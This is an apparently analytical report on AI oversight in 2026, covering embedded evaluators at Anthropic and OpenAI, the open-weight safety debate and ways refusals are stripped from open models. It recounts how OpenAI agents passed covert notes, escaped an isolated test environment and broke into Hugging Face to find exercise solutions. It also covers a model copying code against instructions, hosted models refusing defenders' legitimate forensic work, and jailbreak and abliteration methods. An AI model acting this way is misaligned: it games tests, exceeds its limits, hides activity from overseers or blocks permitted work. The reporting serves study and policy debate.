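Such a center might have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, where only Anthropic's tests supported its claim that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The center could have sent Amazon's report to the other developers, who could have checked the claim on their own models. Those developers would also have had commercial interests, but officials would have had evidence from more than one company.

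Bug bounties, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5 and for the constitutional classifiers, already provide part of the scheme. But the company that runs a bounty decides what counts as a flaw and how much to pay for each one. Longpre and Appel note that developers often limit their bounties to security problems, which would exclude the dieting advice.

### The September 2026 pledges

Governments also test some models before release, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and the US government with Fable 5. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same that day.

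On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy this wording by having an auditor test the finished model, without giving the auditor anything like an employee's access.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material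 and details of model architecture.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, where it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

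OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies how models work internally) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce planned to spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

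The terms differ considerably between evaluators:

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
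| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | Its own report, with possible redactions and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge by the end of November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

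thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He hopes it will be a bridge to full access. Transluce and OpenAI do intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, but so far it has given only one organisation this level of access.

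### Who pays and who chooses

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Other evaluators have closer business ties to the companies. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the two also run a joint business group, and several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's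 own researchers. Thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Gyges argues that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied. He also considers its staff too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. His evidence shows a conflict of interest, but not that it has changed any of METR's findings.

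The companies also choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before sharing secrets with outsiders. Restrictions on whom assessors can talk to are harder to defend, because employees may know of problems nobody has recorded. If an employee without prior approval contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

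Some employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Their account is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, the official channels will miss some of what employees know.

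Evaluators also need enough time and people to use their access. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days there over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators reported this limitation themselves.

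### Who may publish the evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed report on a jailbreak could help an attacker, and training methods are valuable to competitors. An evaluator can also be hacked. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

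Secrecy can also hide the evidence readers need to judge a report. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. A tester using the public service could not have measured this, because some of the models were not public.

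METR could also compare Anthropic's private assessment with its public one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone with inside access could see how close the estimate was to two.

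But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

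Under Anthropic's approach, the public has to trust evaluators who have seen evidence that the public cannot see. Financial audits work in a similar way, but accountants have agreed rules for deciding whether a company's figures are right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for such a system, since it has no settled methods and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. She also argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements. This is a strong argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, but it does not address how a company should handle findings that would help attackers.

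Evaluators have therefore negotiated the right to disclose limits on what they could see or publish. METR can say whether a redaction affected its conclusions and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it requested but did not get. Readers can then judge how much weight to give a conclusion, even if they can't check it themselves.

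### Who can delay a release

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release, so the company or its board still makes that decision. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report, including findings about internal models that the public won't see.

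Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes without the bank's agreement, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Governments can have that kind of authority. The US government forced Fable 5 offline using export controls, which do not depend on a developer's consent. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers designed for the purpose. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses access.

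## The argument that open release makes AI safer

Anyone can examine the internals of an open-weight model without permission, whereas doing so with a closed model requires the developer's consent or a government's authority. Supporters of open release base much of their safety case on this freedom.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer can hire or invite only so many testers, but publishing the weights lets thousands of people with different skills, languages and suspicions examine the model. They find flaws that the developer missed, the developer or someone else repairs them, and users switch to the repaired version. Supporters also argue that open release gives defenders of computer systems the same tools as attackers. And because many organisations hold their own copies, they say, no single company can take the technology away from everyone, whether by cutting off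 access or by failing.

A weakness at any step between examining a model and getting repaired copies to users reduces the benefit of the whole process. If people looked in the right place for 70% of a model's flaws, recognised 70% of those, repaired 70% of the ones they recognised and got 70% of the repairs to users, only about 24% of the flaws would disappear from use. The arguments about defenders and about concentrated power do not depend on these steps, and could hold even if nobody ever found a flaw in an open model.

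### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft published an open letter that makes a version of this case, and more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. Reports give different numbers because the list kept growing. Ergocun counted 25 signatories on the first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gave 32 a day later, including OpenAI. Willison gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's count passed 270 on 3 August. Microsoft has since stopped adding names, and the final list includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

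The signatories write that openness "may be" an important path to safety, and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. They are more definite about closed models, which they say "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified copies are hard to trace. Much of the letter is about other matters, such as cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. The signatories ask the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

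Many signatories would profit from these policies. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that business leaders had been complaining about the price of closed models, and that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir had publicly recommended open ones to control costs. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limit on open weights, which seemed possible after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Signing also did not commit a company to openness, since OpenAI and Google still keep their leading models closed. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest. These interests don't show who is right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence about safety.

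### The comparison with open-source software

The letter's main evidence for its safety claim is the history of open-source software, which the signatories say showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. One success came in March 2024, when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Linux machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it. Freund did not work on XZ Utils, but he could investigate it without anyone's permission. After he published his finding, Linux distributors went back to older versions of the tool, before the back door had reached most users.

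The project's openness had also let the attacker in. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer before adding the back door. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* quotes Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, as saying that many people contribute to open-source projects for free and that it is hard to validate what they contribute.

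Public code can also go unread. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and nobody reported the flaw until 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it independently. By then, about half a million websites were vulnerable. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and few outsiders were checking the code, although anyone could read it.

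The chance of finding a flaw therefore depends on how many people look for it, and how hard. If each reviewer independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw, a thousand reviewers together have a 99% chance of finding it, but ten have only a 5% chance. A popular open-weight model may have millions of users, but most of them probably want to build something with it, not audit it.

### What outsiders have found in open models

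Some people have studied open models and made discoveries that would have been hard to make on closed ones. Qi and colleagues, for example, needed the weights of both safety-trained models and their base versions to discover how heavily refusals depend on an answer's first few words, and then to train a more resistant model.

The automated attack search that Zou and others published in 2023 also relied on open weights, because it required access to the model's internal calculations. The strings it found on open models also worked on closed ones, succeeding on 66% of the test requests against Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% against Anthropic's Claude 2. This alerted developers of closed models to a weakness they shared, but it also showed attackers that they could use an open model to prepare attacks on closed ones.

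Open models can also serve as safeguards. Meta built Llama Guard, a classifier for prompts and answers, from its open-weight model Llama 2 and published it in December 2023. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public benchmarks. A small company can run such a classifier on its own servers and adapt it to its own rules instead of training one from scratch.

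These examples are a good reason to want open models that researchers can study, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. Qi and colleagues used two small models, and Anthropic's automated researchers mostly used even smaller ones. Supporters of openness can reply that some failures, such as deception during long tasks, may appear only in very capable models, so research on small ones would miss them. Developers could partly address this by giving chosen researchers access to a closed model's internals, as Casper and colleagues proposed. But the person who finds a flaw may be someone nobody would have thought to invite, just as Freund found the back door in XZ Utils when he was not auditing it.

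### What published training data adds

Outsiders who have only a model's weights cannot tell whether the developer trained it on the requests they use to test it. If the developer did, the model may pass their tests without being safe.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that evaluators can test fully open-source models with less bias. If a developer publishes its data and recipes for both pre-training and later training, an evaluator can identify test tasks that played no part in the model's development. Results on those tasks are a better guide to how the model will respond to new requests.

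Suppose a safety test has 1,000 harmful requests, 600 of which were in the model's training data. The model refuses 99% of those 600 and 80% of the other 400, so its overall score is 91.4%. An evaluator who can search the training data would discard the 600 and report 80%. The model's failure rate on new requests would be 20%, more than twice the 8.6% failure rate on the full test.

Spelda and Stritecky's main example of full openness is OLMo, for which Ai2 published material ranging from the datasets to models of several sizes. They considered OLMo 2 highly competitive with open-weight models whose data stayed private. In 2025, Ai2 also released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches OLMo's training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A user who gets a false or biased answer can check whether the model may have picked it up from a particular document. Someone with enough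 computing power could then retrain the model without the suspect documents and see whether the problem goes away. This is the closest thing in language models to tracing a software fault to a line of code, though it is far more expensive.

Even when a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator cannot always tell whether the model was trained on the test questions. A search for exact matches will miss a question that was paraphrased or translated. If the developer trained on answers from another company's model, the evaluator may not know what that model was trained on.

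Finding test questions that a model did not see in training also requires the training data, not the weights. The developer of a closed model could let an auditor search that data and then test the model through its ordinary service. The July letter defends open weights and asks for investment in shared datasets, but its signatories do not promise to publish the training data for their own models.

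### What counts as a patch

Once someone has found a flaw, the repair is also easier to understand in software than in a model. The repair for Heartbleed was a few lines of code that checked a message's stated length against its actual length, and any competent programmer could read those lines and see why they worked. A model's weights are harder to understand than even a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which companies sell software when they want to keep the source code private.

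| Step | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Examine it | Read the code and run it | Run the model and measure its internal state |
| Find the cause | Often a few faulty lines | Often a tendency that depends on a great many parameters |
| Repair it | Change the lines and review the change | Retrain the model or add a filter, then repeat the tests |
| Reach users | Most users want the new version | Ordinary users may want it, but attackers keep the old one |

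The developer of an open-weight model can respond to a flaw by fine-tuning the model on examples of better behaviour and publishing the new weights, a 16-gigabyte file for a model of eight billion parameters stored at two bytes each. It can also publish a smaller file of adjustments that users load on top of the old weights, or a classifier to run beside the model. All of these change how often the system misbehaves, but none removes a faulty instruction, so somebody has to test the system again to see whether the flaw is rarer and whether anything else is worse. Researchers have traced some refusal behaviour to small parts of a network, which may eventually allow more precise repairs, although even 5% of a model's neurons is far more than a reviewer could read.

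Getting the repair to everyone is harder still. Some websites were slow to install the Heartbleed fix, but their owners had good reason to install it because the flaw endangered them and their customers. Users of an open model sometimes have the same incentive. A company wants a better version if its assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, or if its hiring model marks down qualified women. With open weights, it can make the repair itself instead of waiting for the developer. In cases of misuse, however, the attacker runs the model himself and benefits from the flaw, so he will keep the old copy.

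This also changes how much it matters who finds a flaw first. Suppose nine in ten of the people searching a program for flaws are honest, and each person is equally likely to find one first. Attackers then find it first only one time in ten, and otherwise a patch soon makes the flaw of little use to them. If a flaw allows people to misuse a published model, attackers can still benefit when an honest researcher finds it first, because they can read the researcher's report and use the technique on a copy that nobody can recall. Often they would not need the flaw at all, because they can fine-tune the refusals away.

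The many-eyes argument is strongest for failures that hurt a model's own users, such as bias, false statements or prompt injection, and weakest for deliberate misuse, the danger people associate with jailbreaks.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The argument about defenders rests heavily on one event. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to stay in an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet.

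OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and some used the service to get online. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

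The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems, using login credentials they had found exposed online and vulnerabilities in the company's software. They went from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the damage to customers was limited to five datasets the agents accessed, which appeared to contain exercises and solutions.

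The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test rather than cause damage. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told her that the agents ran destructive commands to cloud services only as simulations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion using language models that sort its security alerts. To reconstruct the attack, its investigators needed a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the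 models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the attack data and the credentials it referred to never left the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, it found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

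OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the request covered only events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June came before that period, so the main public account of them comes from OpenAI.

### What the breach shows about defenders

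Hugging Face concluded that, before an attack happens, defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves. The case supports this well, because safeguards that stop attackers will also stop some defenders, who may have no time to appeal. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drawing the broader conclusion that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Although Delangue has an interest in the general claim because his business depends on open models, the refusals still happened.

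Some accounts also exaggerate what GLM did. Nvidia's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026), says Hugging Face used GLM both to analyse the attack and to "contain the intrusion". Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* goes further, saying Hugging Face stopped the attack after switching to open models. Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM only with the forensic analysis. It separately lists the steps that ended the intrusion, including closing the entry point, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, and attributes none of them to GLM.

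The investigators needed a model that would process malicious code and run on their own servers. They did not need to examine its weights, so the case is not evidence that public scrutiny makes a model safer. Developers can also address such refusals without releasing weights, by approving security teams in advance for a less restricted version, as OpenAI does. However, sensitive data would still go to an outside company, and teams without approval would still face refusals. Not every victim can do what Hugging Face did, because running a large model takes hardware and skilled staff. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a company with less equipment could analyse such an attack with a much smaller model.

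The breach partly fits the argument by Mozilla's Krikorian that a company can withdraw access only from its own customers. The safeguards stopped a paying customer from investigating, while no provider's usage policy restrained the agents. But the agents were running inside OpenAI, which had switched off its safeguards for the test. The case therefore supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, since Hugging Face saw the attack but could not identify its source. It does not show how attackers use open models. If OpenAI had published the research model's weights, anyone could have run it without safeguards, as OpenAI did.

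Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a model can find 90 of the 100 vulnerabilities in a program. If the program's maker runs the model first, repairs all 90 and gets the new version to every user, an attacker with the same model finds nothing useful. If the maker is slow, or users don't install the update, the attacker has up to 90 vulnerabilities to exploit. Open access makes it easier for defenders to start early but doesn't ensure that they will.

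This reasoning applies to cybersecurity, where the letter argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. It works poorly for biological weapons. A model that helps someone make a pathogen in weeks may also help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance and cited the breach as a reason for it. Help Net Security and Engadget count 27 founding members, while The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?* counts more than 35 inaugural partners. Members include Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were absent at the launch. The members want regulators to treat open models as defensive assets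 and argue that blanket restrictions would weaken defence. Nvidia concedes that people can misuse open models, including by weakening their safeguards, but says these risks are not unique to open systems.

Much of what the members share is ordinary software used with a model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, contributes tools that verify an AI system's identity before it can reach sensitive resources. Hugging Face contributes a file format that prevents people from hiding malicious code in a file of weights. The case for openness is stronger for such software than for the weights, because programmers can find and patch its faults, and the companies that use it want the patches.

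The alliance has also proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes how SAFE would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn those affected and turn repeated failures into shared protections. Even a group that campaigns for openness therefore expects to keep some information about flaws private. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, reports that the alliance presented its SAFE guidelines at the Black Hat security conference in August. The proposal is still open for comment, so there are no results yet.

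Some members also use closed models. IT Brew notes that Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation take part in Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations work with Anthropic's closed Mythos model on cybersecurity. Several members sell security products or computing equipment and would gain customers if more companies ran their own models. The participation of members in both projects suggests that they want access to the best tools, open or closed.

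### Concentrated power and single points of failure

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is better evidence for the argument about concentration than the Hugging Face breach is. Every customer lost access to the model within hours because of a dispute between one company and one government. A hospital or a bank running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working. It would also be protected if a provider raised its prices, changed its rules or went out of business. This benefit does not depend on anyone finding or repairing a flaw.

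An open-weight model can still be a single point of failure if thousands of companies run copies of it. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others, and each company has to install the fix itself. The developer of a closed model can protect all its customers with one change, although a mistake in that change would also affect them all.

Publishing weights spreads the use of a model more widely than the ability to make one. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can attempt it, and everyone else depends on them to keep publishing. When American models refused to help, Hugging Face turned to a model from a single Chinese company. The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time, according to Engadget. A ban could make it illegal to use such models or keep later versions out of the country, though people would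 still have the copies they had already downloaded. Fully open-source projects such as OLMo also let others study how the developers trained the model, but repeating the work still takes a great deal of hardware. Nvidia is a leading supplier of that hardware, though it warns against leaving AI in the hands of a few providers.

Spreading power can also conflict with safety. Publishing a powerful model's weights reduces the risk that a company will abuse its control over access, but it also means that nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If Fable 5's weights had been public when the US government forced it offline, people could have kept using it, which would have been better for users if the government was wrong but would have left no way to act on its warning if it was right.

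## What is lost when model weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw the model and most of its other safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that this loss is permanent, because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems.

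In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to CBS News, Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs its models itself. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no conversations to examine or accounts to ban.

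Refusals do survive the download, since they are part of the weights. So does the model's ignorance of anything its developer kept out of the training data. How much protection remains depends on who has the model:

| Safeguard | What an honest user can do after the download | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Install a published classifier or build one | Leave it out |
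| Monitoring and bans | Monitor their own staff and customers | Work unobserved |
| Repairs and recall | Switch to the corrected version | Keep the old one |
| Refusals | Rely on them, but test them again after any fine-tuning | Train or edit them away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Accept that some legitimate questions go unanswered | Supply the missing knowledge, if he can find it |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can filter requests and ban accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. The largest models are also hard to run privately. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in, has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 750 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a criminal group could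 still run the model if it can rent a server with several data-centre chips.

### How easily refusals come off

In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, showed that further training on ten harmful examples removed most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. The training cost less than $0.20. A year later, Qi and others found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. This helps explain why ten examples were enough, since the training mainly had to change how the model began its answers.

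GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and the researchers altered it through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. So keeping the weights private doesn't prevent this kind of attack if the developer lets customers retrain the model. But OpenAI could screen the training files, ban the customer or close the service. A developer can't do any of this when people retrain a model on their own machines.

Since then, people have learned to suppress refusals by editing a model's weights directly, a technique known as abliteration. An attacker doesn't need to learn it, because others publish the edited models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". That count doesn't measure quality, and many of the entries may be versions of the same few models. Some users want these models for legitimate reasons, such as simulating an attack on their own systems.

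Anthropic measured how editing a model's weights affects its refusals, using GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic's researchers edited the weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of the requests, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the edited model could still do most of its normal tasks.

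*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the tests, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so an independent test would be more convincing. The tests also compared a model on its own with models that had filters around them. Although that makes the comparison a poor measure of which company trains better refusals, it fairly reflects what an attacker would face in practice, since someone who downloads GLM-5.3 faces no filters.

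### Dangerous requests that look like ordinary work

A model can also help attackers without anyone tampering with it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. In SaferAI's evaluation, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

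GLM-5.2 did refuse some requests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities.

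The difference probably comes from how the tasks looked. An exploit-building exercise resembles what a security team does to find out how serious a flaw is, and GLM-5.2 apparently treated it as ordinary work unless the user stated a criminal purpose, which an attacker has no reason to do. The developer of a closed model faces the same ambiguity but can check the account's history or limit such work to approved users.

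GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also had weak refusals. It sometimes declined AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

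GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its users. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, documents or calendar entries, and none took control of the model. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI's software adapted to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. Public weights therefore do not prevent a developer from making a model resistant to prompt injection.

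In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly copying code from memory after being told not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these tests were separate from Irregular's simulated attacks. A company that runs the model on its own servers would have to notice such behaviour without the developer's help.

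### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

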